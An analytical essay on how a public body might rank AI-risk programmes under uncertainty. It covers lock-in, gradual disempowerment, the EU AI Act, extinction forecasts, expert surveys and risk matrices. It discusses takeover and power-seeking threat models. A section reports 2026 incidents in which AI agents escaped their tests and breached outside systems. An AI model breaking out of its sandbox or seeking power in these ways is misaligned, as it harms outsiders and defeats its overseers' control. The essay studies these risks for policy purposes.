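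Suppose a country can adopt an AI system that it will be unable to remove. There is a 70% chance that the system works well and brings a gain of 100, and a 30% chance that it does harm worth 200. Adopting it now is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10

which is better than nothing. But if the country first runs a trial that reveals which kind of system it is, the delay reduces the gain to 80, and a bad result means the country simply does not adopt. Waiting is then worth

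0.7 × (100 − 20) + 0.3 × 0 = 56

The country is 46 better off for waiting, although adoption looked worthwhile from the start.

Even an imperfect trial can justify waiting. If it never rejected a good system but caught a harmful one only a quarter of the time, waiting would be worth 11, still slightly more than adopting at once. If the trial revealed nothing, the delay would bring a loss with no benefit.

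Reversibility matters as much as information. If the country could abandon a harmful system after losing 40 instead of 200, adopting now would be worth 70 − 12 = 58, and it should go ahead. Adopting now is the better choice as long as the loss is below about 47. This is a practical reason for including exit clauses in contracts and keeping trained staff who can do the work without AI, since both make early adoption safer.

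Waiting helps only people who can still learn, however, and reliance on AI might weaken that ability. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's model of technology adoption to people who hand their work to AI. The benefit to each user is

U(n) = P(n)/C + r × n

where n is the number of users, P the quality of the results, C the effort they take, and r the gain from doing what others do. Quality falls as n grows, because errors go unnoticed and people lose the skill to catch them. Suppose C is 1, quality falls from 10 to 6, and the gain from using the same tools as everyone else rises from 0 to 5. Each user's benefit has increased from 10 to 11, so nobody has a reason to leave, although the results have become 40% worse.

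Shared beliefs could get stuck as well. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and AI systems that learn from one another. If N is the number of participants, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the degrees of trust between people and AI, the critical point is

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

The group's estimate moved towards the truth when the left side was 0.9, but settled on a false value in all 15 simulations when it was 1.1. With 101 participants, trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the critical point. The model is simple, and real people can check their beliefs against the world, but the result gives a specific reason why waiting ten years might produce much less evidence than that amount of time would suggest.

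### Acting before the evidence is in

The philosopher David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, the technology has become so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may impose measures that prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave society vulnerable.

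In Arthur's urn, even very poor evidence would justify acting early. Suppose one person chooses the colour of the first ball but picks the better colour only 52% of the time, while another always picks the better colour but can choose only the hundredth ball. The first person does more good on average. However, the urn overstates the case for acting early, because in it early mistakes and early successes are equally easy to make, and the person who acts late chooses only one ball, whereas a determined government might force the colour of fifty.

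The running example is less extreme. Suppose the body has a single budget and thinks the chance of losing control is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which averages to the table's 1%. If it spends the money on work on loss of control now, it prevents 8,000 expected deaths. If it could learn the true figure at once, it would fund surveillance at 0.1% and work on loss of control at 1.9%, and would prevent 10,100 deaths on average, so the information is valuable. But if it had to wait for the information until the later date, when both programmes work less well, it would prevent only 5,060 on average, which is worse than acting now without it.

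*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) recommends evaluating AI infrastructure before dependence on it becomes hard to reverse. This is sensible, but an early evaluation may miss the harms that matter, as Collingridge argued. A body can reduce this problem by preferring early measures that are easy to undo or that produce evidence, such as limited trials and compulsory reports of failures. The audit programme does some of this, but the table leaves out the value of what inspectors would learn.

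### Whether AI could make lock-in permanent

The lock-in discussed so far lasts for decades. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that some choices made this century could shape the future for as long as civilisation lasts. The essay, published by Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, replies to longtermists who think that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade.

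Past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and faced rebellions, invasions and new inventions. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people) might remove these limits. A dominant government could train such a system to enforce a constitution, give it control of the army and police, and store copies in several places. The government could later reload the original to check that newer versions still had the same goals. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that automated soldiers and officials would let a leader rule with far fewer human supporters.

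A government might not need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if failure becomes less likely at each stage. If each stage had a 90% chance of success, the regime would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, and its chance of surviving further stages would keep falling towards zero. If the risk of failure started at 10% and halved at each stage, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. For the risk to keep falling, advanced AI would have to keep making the leaders' power more secure, and do so faster than it helped their opponents.

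MacAskill is not confident that such events will happen. He expects about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. He also questions how much of the future's value would be lost if humans went extinct. If most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another intelligent species would eventually replace us on Earth above 50%. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of space if no civilisation from Earth did. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75% less to the very long-term future than it seems. Both probabilities are guesses, and neither changes how bad extinction would be for the 8 billion people now alive.

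Permanent lock-in could change the ranking for an official who does count the distant future. The surveillance programme lowers the probability of entrenched surveillance by one percentage point, which is 10,000 times the loss-of-control programme's one-in-a-million reduction. If entrenched surveillance had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a permanent worldwide regime, and such a regime would be as bad as extinction, the two programmes would do equal good for the long-term future.

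Reducing one of the two dangers may increase the other. A machine that enforced one constitution for millennia would have to keep its goals unchanged, which developers cannot yet guarantee even for much simpler systems. Progress on controlling AI would make extinction less likely, but it would also make permanent dictatorship more practical if the wrong people used it.

### Losing influence gradually

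Lock-in might happen without a dictator. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system seized power and no single step looked like a disaster.

They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A state that taxed AI companies' profits instead of its citizens' wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would help them replace more people. Companies that refused to replace people would lose to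 their competitors.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain well off but decide very little, and a severe one, in which people cannot afford land, energy or other necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them. They think the severe outcome could end in extinction.

Unlike ordinary economic change, this change would deprive people of the means to reverse it. Strikes, for instance, would have no force if employers did not need the workers. Richards and colleagues expect warning signs to give people a chance to intervene before a catastrophe, but here people would have less power to respond as the signs became clearer. That would favour acting early, for example by protecting citizens' share of income and political power while they can still bargain for it.

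Jedlička doubts Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that the result would be "global and permanent". He expects the European Union's protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party's control of its economy and America's lighter regulation to lead to different outcomes. He adds that AI threatens the jobs of highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. These are good reasons to expect a less uniform decline, but they don't show how long a country could keep people involved in decisions if its rivals grew much faster by removing them.

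Evidence could narrow the disagreement. A long fall in labour's share of income in countries that adopted AI quickly would support the view of Kulveit and colleagues, especially if public services and voting rights weakened at the same time. Jedlička's view would be more plausible if countries with strong protections kept their influence and prosperity.

Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, which makes it hard for funders to decide what to support. A funder may accept that the danger is serious and still be unable to estimate how much another million dollars would reduce it.

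### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act shows how hard it is to regulate early without guessing wrong. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI mainly by use. It would ban a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and put strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. Chatbot providers would have to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine, and most other uses would face few new rules.

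The approach made sense for a system built to do one job. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people began using a single model for tasks ranging from poems to legal briefs. The developer of such a model cannot know which category its customers' uses will fall into. The final law, which entered into force in August 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". A model is in that group by default if training it took more than 10^25 basic calculations. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

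Lawmakers kept the original categories and added an extension. This looks like path dependence, since officials, companies and standards bodies had spent years working with the first design. The result was not clearly worse than a fresh start would have been, because much of the harm from a hiring system does depend on how it is used.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law came into force that postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed the delay in 2025, when the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

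Delaying the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could allow time for better standards, but it could also entrench the systems that the rules were meant to control. Under Article 111 of the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the cut-off moves with the starting date, companies gain over a year to sell systems that may never have to meet the requirements. Repeated delays could also lead to more delays, because companies that expect another postponement will prepare less, and their lack of preparation will then be an argument for postponing again.

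Early rules carry the opposite danger, because they can become outdated and still be hard to change. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 training calculations as a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and training methods that need less computation could make that guide less reliable. The Commission can update the threshold, but changing the Act's basic division of AI systems by use is harder because it requires agreement between the European Parliament and member governments. Consultants, certifiers and large companies that have already paid to comply may resist even a good reform if it would make their investment worthless or help new competitors.

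The amendment shows that the Act is not locked in, since lawmakers changed its timetable within two years. They also used it to extend the original list of forbidden uses, banning AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent from December 2026. But making a law easy to correct also makes it easy to weaken. An expiry date would force lawmakers to look at the evidence again, but it would also let opponents of a good rule defeat it by blocking its renewal.

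## Whether estimates of unprecedented AI disasters can be trusted

In the running example, the public body should choose work on loss of control over work on surveillance only if the chance of disaster is above 0.625%. The table uses an invented figure of 1%. A real body would have to get its estimate from experts or forecasters, and some critics think nobody can provide a useful one.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments using extinction forecasts to restrict what people may do. They argue that a government owes those people a justification, and that a number alone does not provide one. They don't mind people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

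### Frequencies, models and track records

A forecaster can justify a probability with past frequencies. Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of a reference class, a group of similar drivers. Suggested reference classes for extinction caused by AI include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe current technology, and people are worried about future systems.

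A good model can make up for missing data on how often a disaster occurs. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. Some researchers have tried something similar for AI, estimating the computing power a human-level system would need from the number of computations a human brain performs. Even with a correct estimate, they would not know whether people could control such a system.

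Without frequencies or a model, forecasters have to rely on judgement. A good track record may not be enough reason to trust that judgement, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to unprecedented AI disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the usual scoring methods hardly penalise people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts for the logarithmic score, a common scoring method, to show reliably which forecaster is better.

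Exaggeration is easier to detect than that calculation suggests. An investigator could examine only the events to which a forecaster gave a 1% probability. If none of 300 such independent events had happened, she would have good reason to think the forecasts were too high, because there would be only a 5% chance of this result if they were well calibrated. But she would still have to assume that someone who exaggerates the risk of coups and epidemics also exaggerates the risk from AI, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious problem.

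Narayanan and Kapoor suspect most estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer choosing the higher end of her range. They accept that forecasters may also have reasons to guess too low, but set these aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. That burden matters for compulsory audits, but much less when the body is only deciding which research to fund.

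*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities partly on the grounds that they let people check who has been right about AI progress. This is a good reason to publish forecasts of progress, but it does not support forecasts of extinction, since nobody would be left to check them if it happened.

### Resilience instead of prediction

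In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if we do not know whether the true risk is zero but could find out. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects how events might unfold, so more observation is unlikely to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, as a speculative risk like the asteroid.

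The distinction is a good reason to fund research that could settle the question, but not to ignore the risk in the meantime. Until the new measurements arrived, anyone planning for 2032 had to take the asteroid's 2% chance of hitting Earth as seriously as a 2% chance of any equally bad event.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. They favour resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their suggestions include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of failures, and more technical expertise in government. They oppose "nonproliferation", or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by banning openly released models. They argue that this could leave most products relying on a few models, so attackers could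 exploit one flaw in all of those products. A single leak could also defeat the whole policy.

They admit that the two approaches sometimes conflict. Open models would give more people the tools to defend themselves, but would make a superintelligent system harder to contain if one were possible.

They returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking, and they argue that more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification. They think restricting access to AI would gain only a few months, because openly released models follow so closely behind the best private ones.

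Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from computer security. Programs have for years been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders used the same programs to repair their own systems, though for a while fifteen-year-olds could take down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they concede that the American government has so far done little to improve resilience.

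This essay is about misuse, and its argument is weaker for loss of control. Some of the same defences would help, because a well-protected power grid is harder for both criminals and an escaped AI system to attack. But a society cannot recover from extinction, so if losing control could kill everyone, the body also has to prevent the first failure.

Resilience does not remove the need to rank programmes either, because a policy that helps in every scenario may not be the best use of the money in any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor list auditing among the measures that people on both sides support. If loss of control were impossible, the audit programme in the running example would still prevent 2,190 expected deaths, but the surveillance programme would prevent 5,000.

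A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, the two writers cannot be confident that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" it. The objection seems right, because their case against restrictions also depends on forecasts. Those forecasts are about markets, leaks and enforcement, which at least have historical parallels. *Radical Optionality* starts from equally deep uncertainty but stresses that governments cannot wait for transformative AI to arrive, because they will need years to build the institutions to govern it.

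### Doubts about the argument for catastrophe

If there are no frequencies to go on, the estimate has to rest on arguments about what AI systems would do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the best known of these arguments, using a version by Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith's version includes the three steps that Hendrycks and colleagues describe: there will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, making them safe will be difficult, and some of the unsafe ones will seek power. It adds an earlier step, that building such agents will become possible, and two later ones, that humanity will lose all its power to them and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

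Small disagreements about each step produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 26%. With a 40% chance for each step, the chance of catastrophe falls to 0.4%.

Thorstad concentrates on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek it. He accepts that power is useful, but argues that agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To support the prediction of catastrophe, a defender must show that many AI agents would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

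The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example of how this might happen. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad put this example to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. He grants that AI systems can learn the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. But many of these examples involve very simple systems, and none shows anything close to the indifference to human life on which the argument depends.

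Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. In the leading proof, published in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues count the ways of assigning values to an agent's possible future states. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent can shut itself down or move permanently to any of nine other states, and that it values all ten differently. Shutdown has the highest value in only a tenth of the possible arrangements of those values. In this sense, "most" values favour avoiding shutdown.

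Thorstad replies that counting states in this way also supports conclusions it should not. Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of 100 harmless states, which the agent could never leave and where it could only count sheep. One of these states would rank highest in about 92% of the arrangements, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If that is believable, designers have an easy way to make AI safe; otherwise, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

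He adds that training does not assign values at random. His preference for helping an old woman across the street is not a matter of luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her.

These are strong objections to the claim that almost any capable agent would try to take over, but they do not show that a takeover is improbable. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger. GPT-4o's answer shows that a model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent behaves while pursuing a goal. Officials should lower their estimates if they relied on Turner's proof, but they have less reason to do so if they worry mostly about rushed testing and rivalry between companies.

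### Averaging over the doubt

Suppose an official finds the sceptics fairly convincing. She is 90% confident that the chance of losing control is only 0.01%, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and it is 5%. Her overall probability is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.509%

or about 0.5%. That is 50 times the figure she considers most likely, and almost all of it comes from a view she thinks is probably wrong. If she used 0.01%, she would expect the loss-of-control programme to prevent 80 deaths, but on her own beliefs she should expect it to prevent about 4,070. The surveillance programme still ranks first, though narrowly. If her confidence in the pessimists rose from 10% to 12.4%, the loss-of-control programme would overtake it.

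Weak evidence is therefore a good reason to consider a wide range of probabilities, but not to act on the lowest.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that averages can mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, because a few high values can dominate them. Bates gives 1.6% as a best estimate of the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but recommends showing the whole range of possible values. This is good advice for presenting a forecast, but a body that has to spend its budget this year still needs the average, because the number of deaths it can expect to prevent depends on the average.

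Commenters discussing *Dissolving AI Risk* debated whether to use a different average, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and this method multiplies odds together instead of adding up probabilities. It would give the official about 0.02% instead of 0.5%. It can be sensible for combining several forecasters' opinions, because it stops one high guess from dominating. But the official is considering two ways the world might be. If she faced 10,000 such choices and the pessimists were right in 1,000 of them, she should expect about 50 disasters from those alone, whereas the geometric mean would lead her to expect about two in total.

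### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Sceptics have a better argument for lowering some estimates. Every estimate contains errors, and an unusually high one is more likely than a moderate one to be much too high. A careful analyst therefore applies what statisticians call shrinkage, moving the estimate towards a prior, which is what she would have expected before seeing it.

Suppose that programmes of a certain kind prevent 1 death per million dollars on average. Their results have a variance of 1, where the variance is a measure of how widely numbers are spread. An analyst's rough calculation for a new programme gives 100 deaths, but the errors in such calculations have a variance of 99. If both the results and the errors follow bell curves, her best estimate is

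1 + [1 / (1 + 99)] × (100 − 1) = 1.99

deaths, or about 2. The fraction in square brackets is the weight that the calculation deserves. If the error variance were only 1, the weight would be one half and the best estimate would be 50.5.

The example also shows how shrinkage can go wrong. With these variances, the analyst's calculations should usually fall within about 10 of the average, so a result of 100 should almost never occur. If she gets one, she should ask whether the new programme belongs in the same group as the old ones.

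Shrinkage is the right method for a raw estimate, such as an applicant's claim or a quick calculation, when the person who produced it has not allowed for how such estimates usually turn out. If the official's probabilities already include all her doubts, she should average them instead. For example, if she chose her 10% and 5% after considering how often experts exaggerate, shrinking the 0.5% would count that doubt twice.

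The body might have a usable prior for how well its programmes work. Suppose earlier safety projects removed 0.004% of a risk on average, and applicants claim the loss-of-control programme would remove 0.01%. If the variance of the errors in such claims is three times the variance in true effects among projects, the best estimate of the programme's effect is 0.0055%. The programme would then prevent 4,400 expected deaths instead of 8,000, and surveillance would rank first.

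A prior for the chance of losing control is much harder to find. A sceptic who claims that AI catastrophe has no reference class cannot then shrink other people's estimates towards a low figure taken from a reference class. She can argue for a low prior, perhaps using Thorstad's objections, but that argument has to justify the prior without a reference class.

### What a panel of 272 experts thought

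For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Alexander Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

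The average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. Its last column assumes that organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, practical safeguards |
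|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Even with practical safeguards, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe. Five risks stayed above 10%: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment (counted as one risk), and the three in the table at 11% or 12%. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the safeguards, so the experts may have imagined different ones. The biggest risks could also fall the furthest. For both reasons, the public body could not use the last column to decide which programme would do the most good.

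In this study, "catastrophe" can mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy around the world. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which is the harm in the fraud row of the running example, and a million deaths would be equivalent to $10 trillion. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year.

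A 21.5% chance of catastrophe in this sense is compatible with a tiny chance of extinction. Readers could easily miss this in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, because it opens with the 18 risks and defines catastrophe only further down the page. Adding the 24 probabilities together would also be a mistake, because a single disaster could count under several risks.

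The choice of experts may have raised the figures. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the panel nominated themselves or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to answer a long survey about its dangers. Suppose the invited experts who answered gave an average of 21.5% for some risk, and those who didn't answer would have given 5%. The average for everyone invited would then be about 8%. Each expert also rated only risks in their own field, and people may choose a field because it worries them. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

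The experts disagreed most about the likelihood of the worst outcomes and agreed more about who is exposed to AI risks and who should deal with them. For nearly all the risks, they judged AI users and members of the public to be highly or extremely vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues point out that airline passengers also depend on manufacturers and regulators. But aviation has compulsory standards, enforcement and legal liability to protect passengers, and AI mostly lacks these. The finding about vulnerability and responsibility does not depend on any forecast of catastrophe, so the body can rely on it more than on the likelihood estimates.

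### Forecasts of extinction, and the forecasters' record

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction directly in a tournament in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The table shows their estimates, as reported by Narayanan and Kapoor, of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. It also shows how many expected deaths the loss-of-control programme would prevent if each estimate were right.

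| Estimate | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, upper quarter begins at | 12% | 96,000 |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 24,000 |
| AI experts, lower quarter ends at | 0.25% | 2,000 |
| Superforecasters, upper quarter begins at | 1% | 8,000 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 3,040 |

At the 3% median, the body should fund the loss-of-control programme, but at the 0.38% median it should fund the surveillance programme, which prevents 5,000 expected deaths. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons hoping to find models, but found speculation. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

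These figures are much lower than the Delphi panel's, largely because extinction is far worse than a loss of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues note that even earlier tournaments' estimates of catastrophe by 2030, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, concerned far worse events than the panel's. One tournament set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths, compared with the panel's one million.

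Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that such forecasts also leave unclear what the forecaster expects people to do. Someone may give a low chance of extinction because she expects governments to spend heavily on safety. If the body treats her forecast as a reason not to spend, it removes the reason the forecast was low. It should ask forecasters how likely disaster would be if nobody funded the programme.

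Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and the tournament's participants underestimated its speed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters typically expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts typically expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

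Narayanan and Kapoor think that if we trust anyone's estimates of extinction risk, it should be the superforecasters', because in other fields trained forecasters have done better than specialists. The Olympiad result weakens that argument, since the superforecasters were further from the truth than the specialists. But it is only one question, and someone can underestimate AI's mathematical ability and still be right about whether people can control AI.

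Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasting milestones that matter. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as performance in graduate exams. Forecasts of changes in jobs or military spending would be more useful to a government. Such forecasts could help it estimate when powerful systems will arrive, but the government would still have to judge whether anyone could control those systems.

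### AI agents that left their tests

Several times in 2026, AI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test reached outside systems, including in an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and three breaches by Anthropic's. These incidents are the closest thing yet to direct evidence about loss of control. They show that a developer cannot assume its test environment will contain an agent, and that an agent may do serious damage nobody asked for.

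None of the incidents was a loss of control in the sense used by the Singapore Consensus, because the developers had a clear path to regaining control and took it. The incidents do not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake, or that they could have survived a determined attempt to shut them down. The people who configured the tests badly were also partly to blame.

In a 2025 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that a system which followed its instructions in harmful ways would fail in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that people would shut it down and redesign it. The developers paused some of their work, which fits this prediction. But the prediction depends on early failures being minor, and in these cases the agents did real damage to outsiders during tests meant to precede important tasks.

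The incidents should change an official's estimate only if they were more likely to happen in a world where AI is hard to control than in one where it is not. Suppose the official who gave the pessimists a 10% chance of being right thinks such incidents were twice as likely in the pessimists' world as in the sceptics'. Her 10% should then rise to about 18%, and her overall probability of losing control from 0.5% to 0.9%, so she would rank the loss-of-control programme first. If she thinks careless testing would have produced the incidents almost as often in the sceptics' world, her estimate should hardly move. Her ranking should change only if she thinks the incidents were at least about 1.3 times as likely in the pessimists' world.

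Nobody can measure that ratio yet, partly because the public record is incomplete. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could go unreported even in Europe if regulators read the law too narrowly. It cites two more cases that came to light later, one involving RubyGems, a software package distributor, in May 2026 and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, because that also depends on how many tests passed. Regulators could make this evidence much more useful by requiring developers to report both numbers.

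## Methods for combining the considerations

A public body that has no reliable estimate of the chance of losing control of AI still has to choose a programme. Many organisations in this position use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) report in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that the World Health Organization uses matrices for drinking water and acute public health events.

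AI developers and researchers sort risks in similar ways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews developers' safety policies and gives developers credit for putting the most severe and probable risks first. One developer scored 75% on that criterion but 0% for having a precisely defined risk-modelling method. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots the 24 risks from the Delphi study by severity and likelihood, as points on a chart instead of in cells.

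### How a risk matrix can misrank risks

Suppose a matrix has two bands for likelihood and two for severity. A hazard counts as likely if its probability is above 50%, and as severe if it would kill more than 500 people out of a possible 1,000. Hazards that are both likely and severe are rated high, those that are neither are rated low, and the rest are rated medium.

| Hazard | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Rating |
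|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | Medium |
| B | 45% | 450 | 202.5 | Low |

Hazard B has two and a half times the expected harm of hazard A but a lower rating. The errors are worst when likely hazards are mild and unlikely ones are severe. If the probability and the share of the 1,000 people killed always add up to 0.9, as they do for A and B, every medium hazard has less expected harm than every low one, so an official would do better choosing between them at random than following the ratings. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. The running example also has this pattern.

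Better-placed borders can't remove the problem completely. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out the proof. Hazards with the same expected harm lie on a curve,

probability × severity = n

which slopes downwards, while the borders between cells are horizontal or vertical. Imagine a low cell directly to the left of a high one, and draw the curve through the middle of their shared border. Part of the low cell lies above the curve and part of the high cell lies below it, so some low hazards are worse than some high ones. To keep the two apart, a matrix needs medium cells between them, and therefore at least three ratings.

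Cox also requires that a small increase in probability and severity not move a hazard straight from low to high, and that hazards with equal expected harm get the same rating as far as a grid allows. On a three-by-three matrix with equal bands, only one arrangement meets all his requirements. The cell for the most likely and most severe hazards is high, the row of least likely hazards and the column of least severe hazards are low, and the other three cells are medium.

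If the severity scale ran from zero to 8 billion deaths in three equal bands, this matrix would rate all three risks in the running example as low, even though their expected harm ranges from 9,500 to 80 million deaths.

An analyst could use severity and likelihood bands that each cover a tenfold range, and add the band numbers. That would put the three risks in the right order, but a hazard with a higher total could still have as little as a tenth of the expected harm of one with a lower total. This method would also need many more severity bands than most organisations use. In the criteria that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted from Britain's National Health Service, any incident leading to death goes in the top severity band, so one death and 8 billion deaths would count the same.

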